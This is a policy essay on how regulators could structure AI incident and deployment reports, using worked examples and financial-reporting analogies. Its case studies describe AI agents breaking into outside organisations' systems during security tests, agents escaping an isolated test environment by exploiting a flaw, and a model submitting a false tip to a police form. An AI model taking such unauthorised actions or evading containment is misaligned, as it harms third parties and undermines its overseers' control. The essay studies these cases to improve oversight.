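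Dixon and Frase's seven factors contain more information, including how many people the harm affected, how long it lasted and whether anyone could remedy it. But Dixon and Frase leave a rating scale to future work, and an official cannot tell from seven separate answers which report to read first.

Developers should report facts, and the regulator should judge severity. Banks report the terms and value of a swap, and supervisors calculate how dangerous it is. Similarly, a developer could report the number of deaths and injuries, the financial loss, the number of organisations affected and the hours of disruption, and separately describe the worst outcome that was likely. If the regulator later changed its severity scale, it could apply the new one to old reports.

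Cause is harder because it depends on an investigation and nobody has settled on the categories. The OECD's options mix how much the AI system contributed ("direct cause", "contributing factor") with what went wrong ("human error"). Dixon and Frase's January 2025 list had two groups, technical factors and everything else. By November, another CSET report had six types of "harm mechanisms", according to *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks* (Mitchell, 2025).

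Even a single company can change its view of what caused an incident. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described its models' intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making the model behave as intended). In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had acted recklessly and dismissed signs that the systems were real. A form with a single field for cause would have recorded the wrong answer for six weeks, or permanently if nobody updated it.

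The developer should explain in its own words what caused the incident, choose one or more categories, and mark the answer as provisional or final. The regulator should record which version of the category list the developer used, so that readers don't mistake a new category for a new kind of incident.

### Dates

The only date on California's form is that of the incident. The legal deadline runs from the date of discovery, so an official cannot tell from the form whether the developer reported on time. New York's form has the same gap.

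A report needs at least four dates: when the incident began, when it ended, when the developer discovered it and when the developer told the people affected. The intervals between these dates are often the most useful part. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions in July. The earliest happened in April, and the company found all three on 24 July. On 27 July it told the two affected organisations it could reach, neither of which had noticed anything.

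An official who has only the dates of the incident and the report cannot tell whether a long delay came before discovery, which suggests that the developer's monitoring is weak, or after it, which suggests that the developer was slow to tell anyone.

### "Unknown" as an answer

Three days after an incident, a developer may not know half the answers. If the form does not accept "unknown", the developer will guess or leave the field blank, and blank fields were one of the worst problems with the early swap data. But if "unknown" is too easy to enter, developers may use it to avoid work or embarrassment.

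EU rules on securitisation show both sides of this. A securitisation is a bundle of loans, such as mortgages, that a lender sells to investors, and the lender has to report details of the loans. If it has a valid reason for not giving a detail, it can enter one of five "no data" codes. ESMA describes four of them:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **ND1** | The lender never collected the information, because its lending rules did not require it |
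| **ND2** | The lender collected it but has not loaded it into its reporting system |
| **ND3** | The lender holds it in a separate system |
| **ND4** | The lender has it but can provide it only after a later date |

The reports used none of the codes in only 45.3 percent of cases. Lenders may have legitimate reasons to use them, since an old mortgage file may lack a detail that nobody wanted at the time, but ESMA warns of possible "excessive reliance" on the codes. The repositories that collect the reports publish a completeness score based on how often each code appears, and national supervisors look for overuse.

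The codes are still much better than blanks. ND1 means that the information does not exist, while ND2 and ND3 mean that the lender could supply it by improving its systems. A supervisor can therefore press for information marked ND2 or ND3 and stop asking for information marked ND1.

An AI form could have its own four codes for unanswered questions: not yet known, never recorded, withheld and not applicable. A developer that chose "not yet known" would have to give a date by which it expected to answer. "Never recorded" would be worth investigating in itself, because a developer's failure to keep logs of what its agent did may be a bigger problem than the incident.

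Developers should not be able to enter these codes in some fields, because a developer always knows its own name, the date it discovered the incident and, except in rare cases, which model was running. Members of the public should be able to use the codes in more fields. Counsel Stack's text of SB 53 lists the same four items for their reports as for developers' reports, including whether the incident involved internal use, which an outsider often won't know.

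### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

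SB 53 did not require a report, since nobody died or was injured and the event was far below the catastrophic threshold. If Anthropic had filed one anyway, California's four items might have read like this:

1. **Date:** 18 July 2026.
2. **Why it qualifies:** It does not. This is a voluntary report.
3. **Statement:** A model submitted a false tip to a police website. The site treated the tip as spam.
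4. **Internal use:** Yes.

The account is accurate, and an official could understand it in seconds. But nobody could use it to find other incidents involving the same model, or learn that the police had heard nothing for 81 days. A fuller record would contain these fields as well as a written account:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Incident code** | ANT-2026-0041 (invented) |
| **Model and version** | Claude Haiku 4.5, with Anthropic's exact version code |
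| **Setting** | Anthropic's own use, on live websites |
| **What the model did** | Submitted a false tip through a police form |
| **Start and end** | 18 July 2026 |
| **Date of discovery** | Anthropic would supply this |
| **Who discovered it** | Anthropic |
| **Affected party told** | 7 October 2026 |
| **Outcome** | Near miss |
| **Known harm** | None; the tip did not reach investigators |
| **Worst likely harm** | Wasted police time, or suspicion of an innocent person |
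| **Developer's safeguards** | Anthropic would state whether each worked, failed, was off or did not exist |
| **What prevented harm** | The police website's spam filter |
| **Cause** | Provisional: the model submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone |
| **Outside companies involved** | None known |
| **Linked incidents** | Forms that Claude submitted on another government website |
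| **Response** | Changes to training; notice to the police and the White House |

Three of these entries would matter most to a regulator. The linked incident suggests the failure was not a one-off. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists wrongly submitted forms as one of four categories of unintended behaviour, and says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. The spam filter belonged to the website, so the regulator would want to know whether anything at Anthropic would have stopped a more convincing tip. The date of discovery would show how many of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about the problem.

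Some entries, such as the event's label, are open to argument. The event is a "near miss" under Dixon and Frase's definitions, but the OECD would call it a "hazard". The police might object to both labels, since their statement emphasised that unsolved cases involve grieving families. The regulator can use the record without settling this, because the facts in the other fields are the same under any label.

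### One cause, several break-ins

The intrusions during security tests are harder to count. In July, Anthropic reported that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during six test runs, four of which affected the same organisation. All six runs used environments from one outside testing company, and a single misconfiguration had left those environments connected to the internet. The total could reasonably be one, three or six, depending on whether the report counts misconfigurations, affected organisations or test runs.

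An official who wants to know how many victims to contact needs the count of three. An official who wants to know how many problems to fix needs the count of one. A researcher estimating how often models behave this way needs the count of six, along with the number of runs in which they did not.

The best solution is to record one incident for each organisation affected, with a field for the number of runs and a code for the shared cause. Anthropic's first disclosure would then appear as three incidents with one cause. When the company later found a fourth incident, from January, in another of the same partner's tests, the regulator could have added it under the same code. The total would have risen to four, but readers could have seen that the problem was not new.

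OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face would have a different cause code because its agents escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown flaw, while Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. Days after disclosing the hack, OpenAI said it had found three more incidents, according to CBS News. Their cause codes would depend on how the models got out.

In all these cases, though, the developer had switched off some of its usual safeguards for a security test and relied on an environment it wrongly believed was sealed. A broad category such as "failed containment of a test" would let an official find the cases together, while the cause codes would still distinguish them for anyone deciding what to repair. Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. If the safeguards field in its reports had said only that no safeguard stopped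 the model, an official might have concluded that those protections had failed.

The field for outside companies may be the most valuable in a case like this. If the testing company had other clients, an official could have asked them the same day to check their own tests. A similar check happened without a regulator after OpenAI disclosed its hack on 21 July. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and it found its three incidents the next day. Anthropic could do this because OpenAI had explained what kind of failure to look for.

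### Fields or free text

US banks send the Treasury's financial crime office two kinds of report. Reports of large cash transactions use fixed fields, while reports of suspicious activity combine fields with a written account. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* describes the second kind as messier and harder to analyse, but "much better at catching new problems and criminal activity". Written accounts are likely to help catch new problems in AI incident reports too, because many AI incidents are of new kinds.

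Language models have strengthened the case for free text. A regulator could ask developers for a detailed account and have a model extract the fields. It could also add a field years later and have the model fill it in for every old report, which a fixed form doesn't allow. The amount of reading is no longer an obstacle. When Anthropic widened its search for intrusions, a first scan selected 9.2 million of about 481 million records, and Claude then reviewed all 9.2 million.

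But software cannot extract a fact that the author left out. The statement in the California example does not mention the model's version, the date of discovery or Anthropic's safeguards. Software might infer from the story that a safeguard failed, when there may have been none. If an account does not mention injuries, that may be because nobody was hurt or because the developer never asked.

A search also can't find incidents in records it doesn't include. Anthropic's first review used AI agents to search about 141,000 test runs, but it missed a set of tests that also had internet access, including the one in which the January intrusion happened. The company found those records in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator.

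Unlike free text, an empty field forces someone at the company to find the answer. Fields should therefore cover facts that a developer must look up or count, such as versions, dates, numbers of people and the state of each safeguard. The written account should give the order of events and explain why they happened. Regulators can use a model to add labels, but they should store these separately from the developer's answers and link each label to the sentence it is based on. If a developer reports in a field that a safeguard worked but its written account suggests otherwise, the regulator can ask about that discrepancy.

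### One report or several

A single report is cheaper and easier to file, and it gives the developer time to investigate. A later deadline should make the report more accurate, but it also leaves other developers exposed to the same problem for longer.

The Anthropic intrusions show how quickly a single report can go out of date. If the 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 had applied, it would have run from 24 July to 8 August. A report filed then would probably have described three incidents caused mainly by an operational failure, the earliest in April. By 9 September there were four known incidents, the earliest in January, and Anthropic had reassessed its models' behaviour. SB 53 would not have required the company to update its report.

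Staged reports, like those that EU financial firms file after technology failures, avoid the choice between speed and accuracy. For AI incidents, the stages could be:

| Stage | When | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Within 72 hours of discovery | Incident code, model, known dates, a few sentences on what happened, and whether the danger continues |
| **Full report** | After 30 days | Every other field, with an answer or a reason for not having one |
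| **Closing report** | When the investigation ends | Final cause, performance of each safeguard, repairs and linked incidents |

The notice should be short enough for an engineer to write during the incident. The main danger of reporting in stages is that the final report never arrives. Developers may lose interest once the publicity is over, or their lawyers may prefer to keep the investigation open. The regulator could use the date attached to each "not yet known" to follow up, and it should count unfinished reports in its statistics.

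Each new version of a report should be numbered, so that the latest is easy to identify, and should not overwrite earlier versions, because they show what the developer believed at the time. If a company nearly always blames a faulty setting at first and the model's own behaviour in the end, officials will know how much to trust the explanation in its next notice.

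## What should an AI deployment report contain?

A deployment report would show how much people use a developer's models. Officials need that figure to judge whether ten failures in a year is a lot, and incident reports don't provide it because each describes one failure. A deployment report would also show which tools and systems each model can reach, what work models do inside the company, and which products rely on the same safeguard, so that officials know which others to check if it fails in one.

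### Ten incidents each

In this invented example, Developer A runs a popular chatbot and Developer B sells coding agents to businesses. An agent hour is one AI agent working for one hour.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidents in the year** | 10 | 10 |
| **Users** | 50 million | 500,000 |
| **Requests** | 5 billion | 50 million |
| **Agent hours** | 10 million | 100 million |
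| **Incidents per billion requests** | 2 | 200 |
| **Incidents per million agent hours** | 1 | 0.1 |

Developers A and B had the same number of incidents. Developer A handles a hundred times as many requests, so its incident rate per request is a hundredth of Developer B's. But every request to Developer B starts an agent that works for two hours on average, while only one in a thousand requests to Developer A starts one. Developer A's incident rate per agent hour is therefore ten times Developer B's.

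The right unit depends on the type of incident. Requests are a sensible unit for dangerous advice from a chatbot. Agent hours are better for break-ins by agents, but then the official should count only incidents that involved agents. If all of Developer B's incidents involved agents and only one of Developer A's did, the two developers have the same rate, 0.1 per million agent hours.

Deployment reports can't be compared if developers use different units. If Developer A reported 50 million users and Developer B reported 50 million requests, their deployments would appear to be the same size. A regulator should therefore require both requests and agent hours, and define them. For example, it should specify whether agent hours include time spent waiting for a person's reply. User counts are less useful, because one business account may serve thousands of employees.

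A deployment report should give the total number of test runs separately from other use. Anthropic's first search for intrusions covered about 141,000 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500. Dividing those six by all of Claude's use would make the problem look negligible.

Usage figures let an official ask why a developer has reported no incidents in a billion agent hours, but the figures cannot correct for poor monitoring.

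### What developers disclose now

Developers publish transparency reports and system cards that describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards when it is released. Most contain little about how the model is used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 41 out of 100 overall and 25 percent on the indicators about usage data. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. The overall average was 58 the year before, but changes to many of the indicators may explain part of the fall.

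Some developers do not have usage totals for their models. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, told the researchers that they lacked information from the companies that run their models. A regulator would have to get the totals for such models from those companies.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that the leading developers have since made significant progress in sharing usage information. It also concluded that providers that host their own models can track how people use them without compromising privacy.

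Published information is also hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 models on Hugging Face and found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage. The study then used language models to score the documentation of 50 models for completeness, and xAI was among the companies that scored about 80 percent. Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100. How open a developer looks can depend on the scoring criteria. Mamirov and colleagues based 45 percent of their score on safety tests and critical risks, while Wan and colleagues based about a third of theirs on data, computing power and other inputs.

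AI companies' disclosures differ even on a narrow subject. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examines what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed about whether a monitor can catch harmful behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Each of the paper's five indicators had been reported by at least one company, but none had reported all five, and the companies' different methods made the results hard to compare. Because some company has already reported each indicator, a rule requiring all five would not be impossible to meet.

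A published safety test is useful only if it describes the model people are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared nine companies that sell access to models over the internet. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one tested. A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, so a usage total under that name would combine several models.

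Even less information is available about agents. Only four of the agents in the AI Agent Index had their own system cards, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Many developers document the underlying language model but disclose little about the safety of the agent built on it, including its tools and memory.

Confidential reports may contain more than public ones, but the rules for them are loose. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California and New York require summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally, but not the evidence behind those assessments. Neither state's law specifies which changes to a model require an update between summaries.

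The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to describe how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing other models. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026), the Code does not specify which facts about internal use the description must include. One developer could therefore comply with a paragraph and another with a table of monthly figures.

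### The US reporting rules of 2023 and 2024

The US federal government once planned to collect regular reports from frontier developers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required them to report on their training of powerful models, on who held the weights, and on the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the state laws now use, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on genetic sequences. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that the order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain or what form to take.

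In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting duty quarterly. Companies would have told the department about large training runs under way or planned for the next six months, and then answered its questions. The department had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Even if both had survived, officials would have learned much more about training and security than about how people used the finished models.

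Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a broader system. Developers would tell the government where they had deployed each model, what tasks it performed, and how much people used it. Competitors and outside experts would receive reports about risks, incidents and safeguards, but not this deployment information. A developer would get other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. The proposal left open whether developers should report on fixed dates or when a model crossed a capability or risk threshold.

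### Three designs

A regulator could require developers to update a register whenever something changes, send totals at regular intervals, or keep detailed records and answer questions about them. Trade reporting ran into three problems that could recur under any of these designs. Firms sent the same details day after day, left contracts marked as open after they had ended, and had to report collateral for each trade although they managed it for whole portfolios.

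| | Repeated data | Stale records | Facts at the wrong level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Register updated on change** | Little, if minor changes are grouped | The main danger | Avoidable if each safeguard has its own entry |
| **Periodic totals** | Little | Few, because a retired model has no use to report | Likely, if one total covers many products |
| **Records queried on demand** | None | Depends on the developer's own records | Any level the developer has logged |

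**A register** would be the quickest to consult after an incident, but someone would have to decide which changes matter. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large shift in a model's abilities, or in what it refuses to do, would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require new documentation. If the developer changed a component around the model, such as its standing instructions, tools or a filter that blocks dangerous requests, it would have to log the change within a set time.

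The component trigger covers changes that the model's name would not reveal, but it could produce many trivial entries. A developer that adjusted the instructions of 40 products every day would log 14,600 changes a year. A better rule would require immediate updates only when a developer switches off a safeguard or gives a model access to a new kind of system, and would let developers report all other changes together each quarter.

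Stale entries are harder to prevent, because nobody at the company has much reason to close one. Retirement can also happen in stages. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. A register with one retirement date per model would have been wrong for those 143 days. Each service that offers a model needs its own entry and end date, and developers should confirm their open entries every quarter. The regulator should mark an unconfirmed entry as doubtful instead of deleting it, since the model may still be running.

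**Periodic totals** are simple and show how much models are used, but they can hide rapid growth. Suppose agents built on a model work for 1 million hours in January, 5 million in February and 9 million in March. A quarterly report would show only the total of 15 million hours, not the ninefold growth. Growth within a quarter matters for spotting danger early. Archegos, for example, built up much of its position in about two months. Developers could still file quarterly if they gave a separate figure for each month.

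**Records queried on demand** contain the most detail and keep sensitive information at the company until an official needs it, but the official has to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper point out that under the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, officials could demand code, data and model weights but would first need to know which companies to investigate. All developers would also still have to log use in the same units.

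The best choice is to combine a short register, monthly totals filed each quarter, and detailed logs that developers must keep for a fixed period. Officials can use the register to decide which log records to request. They can use the totals to check the register, because an open entry with no use is probably out of date, and a closed entry with heavy use is certainly wrong.

### What to record, and where

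Safeguards could cause the same trouble as collateral if the form listed them separately under each product. Suppose one filter protects 40 products and the developer switches it off. The developer would have to correct 40 entries, and any it missed would wrongly show a product as protected. If the filter had its own entry, linked to the 40 products, the developer would have to correct only that entry.

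| Entry | What it contains | When the developer updates it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Permanent code, the model it was developed from, date of first use inside or outside the company, and the safety tests that apply to this version | When it trains a new version |
| **Deployment** | Model code, product or internal task, who can use it, who hosts it, start and end dates | At the start and end, with a quarterly confirmation |
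| **Access** | Tools and outside systems the model can reach, and how long it can work without a person checking | When access widens; otherwise quarterly |
| **Safeguard** | What it is meant to stop, which deployments it covers, whether it is running | Immediately if the developer switches it off; otherwise quarterly |
| **Use** | Requests and agent hours for each deployment, by month | Quarterly |

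An incident report that gives the deployment's code can then leave out most of these details. The official would look up which safeguards and tools the model was supposed to have and compare them with the developer's account of what happened.

The model entry should also contain a hash, a short string that is calculated from a file and changes if the file changes. An auditor could use it to check that a company is running the model that was tested. The model-hosting company Replicate already identifies each version this way, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A hash of the weights alone would not reveal a change to the model's instructions or filters, so the developer should calculate another hash for those.

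### Models used only inside the company

These entries may matter most for internal models. Kwon and Casper write that companies often use "helpful-only" versions for research, which try to comply with any request. Companies can also let internal models edit experimental code and launch training runs. Internal models have no customers to notice when something goes wrong, and a model that never goes on sale has no release date to prompt a report.

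Definitions of an internal model differ. Kwon and Casper include only models available exclusively inside the developer. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work there, such as AI research, safety testing or producing training data, even if the public can use it too. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding product, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Only Charnock and colleagues' definition would count that as internal deployment. Their broader definition is better for a register because a mistake by Codex during training could affect the next model whether or not customers also use Codex.

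Charnock and colleagues suggest more than a dozen questions about such models. They would give priority to four:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- how the models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- which safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The last is the most informative, but the figure depends on the unit. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 changes to its training code in a month. People review 900 changes of 10 lines each, but nobody reviews the other 100, which were written by agents and are 810 lines each. The developer could truthfully report that people had reviewed 90 percent of the changes or 10 percent of the lines. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues would let developers measure internal models' share of computing work in operations, processor hours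 or tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), but a regulator should pick one unit.

They gave lower priority to the number of internal deployments and how long each has been running. But a register would need a list of these deployments anyway, and without it officials could not tell whether a report had left out a model. Charnock and colleagues also expect compiling the list to be one of the main set-up costs, so developers would already have paid for it.

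One proposal is to require a report whenever internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. The fixed deadline is sensible because it still applies if a developer decides that nothing significant has changed. The EU's AI Act may not require reports on models that never leave the company, because whether it covers purely internal deployment at all "remains an open question", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

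Officials cannot easily check what a company says about models that outsiders never see. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this and point to an assessment in which METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Confidentiality, security and cost

Developers have good reasons to worry about disclosing some of this information. An entry for a new internal model could reveal a product to competitors months before its release. Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosing how much computing power a company devotes to automating its research might push rivals to do the same. A detailed description of a company's safeguards would help anyone trying to get around them, including a model that could read it.

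Most of this is a reason to restrict access to the register rather than leave it empty. The register can list what each safeguard is meant to stop and whether it is running, without explaining how it works. Officials who need the technical details could inspect them at the company. Spies would still want the register, because it would show which powerful models exist, what they can reach and which protections are off. If a government cannot keep the register secure, it should collect less information until it can.

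Reporting can also discourage developers from looking for problems. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some companies from testing rigorously, and suggest protecting companies from liability arising from their reports. That protection should not cover liability for the harm itself, or a company could escape responsibility for an accident by reporting it.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of what these reports would cost. Charnock and colleagues did not calculate one, but they expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up the process. Later reports could reuse material that developers already prepare for system cards and for their confidential summaries. The total should be far below the cost of trade reporting, because only a few dozen companies would have to file.

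The regulator could publish combined usage figures, but only if enough developers contribute to them. If a total covers only two developers, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

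## Who should collect, check and analyse AI reports?

The office that collects AI reports has to notice what developers leave out, and it will have few staff to do this. California's governor proposed two positions for the office that collects incident reports there, and New York's AI office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026. Offices this small can read ten reports a year, but they will need evidence from other people to check those reports.

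### Two positions in California

The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES, the state's emergency office, to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Cal OES would have 1,914 positions in total. The same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 for the office to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. In March 2026 the committee's staff recommended leaving the SB 53 request open, so the final figure may differ.

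The agenda describes the money as paying for ways to submit incident reports and confidential risk summaries, but does not mention analysing them. The CFTC similarly started with a duty to report swaps and no system that could search the reports. The Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year, more than three times as much as the office that reads the reports.

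The state's cybersecurity centre runs the reporting portal, according to Cal OES. Its staff should be able to understand reports about stolen model weights or a hacked company, but they may need outside help with reports about a model that deceived its developer.

The first full-time hire at New York's new office, DIGIT, was its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. Spangler reports that DIGIT will also write annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. Its parent, the Department of Financial Services, could lend it staff who know how to examine companies. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state is also opening an AI research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in funding. DIGIT could ask the centre's researchers for technical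 advice.

In Illinois the reports go to an emergency management agency and the attorney general, neither of which specialises in AI. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission, but they oversee the whole AI Act, and incident reports are a small part of that work.

Some of the governments' best technical staff work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Both test frontier models, but the state laws and the AI Act do not require developers to send them incident reports. *AI incident reporting*, a paper by Shaffer Shane for the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, urged the UK government to build a team that could investigate incidents, perhaps starting with a pilot database. The paper warned that officials would otherwise learn about new harms from the news.

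### One collector or several

When authorities split derivatives data among themselves, each one received different trades and could miss a danger that was obvious in the total. The three US states will mostly receive reports of the same AI incidents, because a developer whose model is used nationwide must report to all of them. Merging their files would reveal few new incidents, but it would save work. Otherwise, three small offices will each need someone who understands how an agent escapes from a test environment, just to analyse the same incident.

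The EU will probably receive some reports that no US state does, because a single death can trigger its reporting duty. An exchange between the EU and the states would therefore add the most information, but it is also the hardest to arrange. SB 53's list of bodies to which California may pass reports does not include foreign authorities.

Derivatives regulators took years to remove similar obstacles. In a 2015 peer review, the Financial Stability Board found that privacy and secrecy laws in many countries stopped firms from naming their counterparties in reports, and that many authorities could not get data held abroad. Some firms "masked" foreign counterparties by replacing their names with codes that supervisors could not interpret. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act required foreign regulators to promise to cover certain legal costs before they could see a repository's data. Many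 could not lawfully make that promise, but Congress did not repeal the requirement until December 2015, three years after reporting began.

AI regulators can get round such laws more easily, because the developer whose secrets are at stake also files the report. The form could include a box where the developer agrees to let the recipients share the report with one another. The laws would still have to permit the exchange, but an office would no longer have to weigh the developer's confidentiality each time.

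Separate forms also mean more paperwork. If California, New York, Illinois and the EU each required a notice, a full report and a closing report, a developer would file 12 documents about one incident. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this for other kinds of accident. It takes a single report and passes it to the relevant agencies, such as the environmental regulator for a spill or the railroad regulator for a train crash, according to Wei and Heim.

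The main argument against a single database is that it would hold every developer's unrepaired weaknesses in one place. It could also fail for everyone at once. Cal OES has faced a similar choice between one provider and several in its project to replace California's emergency call system. It first divided the work among four vendors, found that faults were hard to resolve between them, and now wants one statewide provider. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee warns that relying on one provider could lead to a statewide outage, as happened in Pennsylvania in July 2025.

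The best compromise is to have developers file reports in one place and to store the reports in several. A shared portal would send each report to the authorities entitled to it and keep only an index with the incident's code, the model's code, the dates and the list of recipients. Someone who stole the index would learn that a model had failed, but not how to make it fail again. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* makes a related proposal, with one authority setting minimum requirements and other agencies adapting them. It warns that leaving the design to individual states would probably produce inconsistent data. The existing platform for financial regulators that Narayan proposes using could provide the secure channel without a new law.

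### Should the collector be able to punish?

People report more freely to an organisation that cannot fine them. US aviation has used this principle since 1975. Pilots and other staff send voluntary reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. The system has received more than 2 million reports.

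NASA runs a similar programme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies had joined by 2022, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join than the railroads, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Removing names from the reports would not help much. If a report describes hundreds of agents attacking a company that hosts AI models, people in the field will know which developer wrote it.

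In the nine industries Wei and Heim studied, regulators usually run the compulsory reporting systems, and organisations without regulatory powers usually run voluntary ones for learning. Few systems serve both enforcement and learning. California comes closest to separating the two, because Cal OES receives the reports and only the attorney general can sue, though the law does not keep the reports from the attorney general. Illinois sends every report directly to the attorney general, which is likely to make developers' lawyers cut each one to the legal minimum.

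CSET wants to combine compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people in the industry, and reports from the public. The evidence for using more than one channel is fairly good. In healthcare, CSET found that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. But compulsory systems mostly cover severe harm, and in one hospital study less than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm. A voluntary channel could collect the near misses that state laws leave out.

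CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate major incidents. The US has one for transport, the National Transportation Safety Board, which finds the causes of crashes and cannot punish anyone. A similar agency for AI could have a small permanent staff because it would have few cases, but it would need the legal power to secure a developer's logs quickly, since an AI agent or an employee could alter them.

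### Who else might know

An AI incident has no counterparty to file a second report, so officials have to look for other people who saw part of it.

| Source | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Users and victims** | The harm, and when it began | They may not know that an AI model caused it |
| **Cloud providers** | When a model ran and how much computing it used | They may not know what it was doing, and some are developers or investors themselves |
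| **Employees and contractors** | Incidents that the company decided not to report | They risk their jobs |
| **Auditors** | Whether the company followed its own procedures | The developer pays them, and they arrive after the event |
| **Evaluators inside the company** | Internal data, and explanations from staff | The company usually decides what they see and publish |

Consumers rarely report product problems to the government. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81 percent of those who reported a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a public authority. A regulator that relies on the public to report through its portal will therefore miss most complaints. It should require developers to keep the complaints they receive and to say in each incident report whether any concerned the same failure.

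Cloud providers could check a deployment register more easily than an incident report. If a developer's register listed no internal models in March but its cloud provider recorded heavy computing that month, an official would have reason to ask about it. The provider's records would not show whether the developer was training, testing or using a model. For developers that own their data centres, officials would have no outside provider to ask.

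Employees are the only independent check on an incident that leaves no trace outside the company. SB 53 protects those who reveal critical risks or breaches of the law, and in September 2026 New York's attorney general publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development. But legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections, according to the California State Assembly analysis. This gap matters because developers hand some of their riskiest work to other firms. All of the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in environments built by an outside testing company, whose engineers might have been the first to notice a bad connection. Restoring protection for contractors would cost the state almost nothing.

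Auditors will be of limited use for incident reporting until legislators widen their job, since even Illinois law does not clearly require them to check whether a company reported every incident. An auditor could look for unreported incidents by taking a random sample of alerts from the company's own monitoring and asking what happened to each one.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best recent test of an outside evaluator concerned a risk report, not an incident. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report acknowledging that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, the outside evaluator, read both the public report and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found.

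The private report estimated a speed-up of just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

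The public statement was consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it didn't say how close the figure was to 2 or how unsure the company was about it. No automatic check would have caught this, because if a form had asked whether the speed-up exceeded two, "no" would have been a complete and valid but misleading answer.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models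 rather than on what it had observed.

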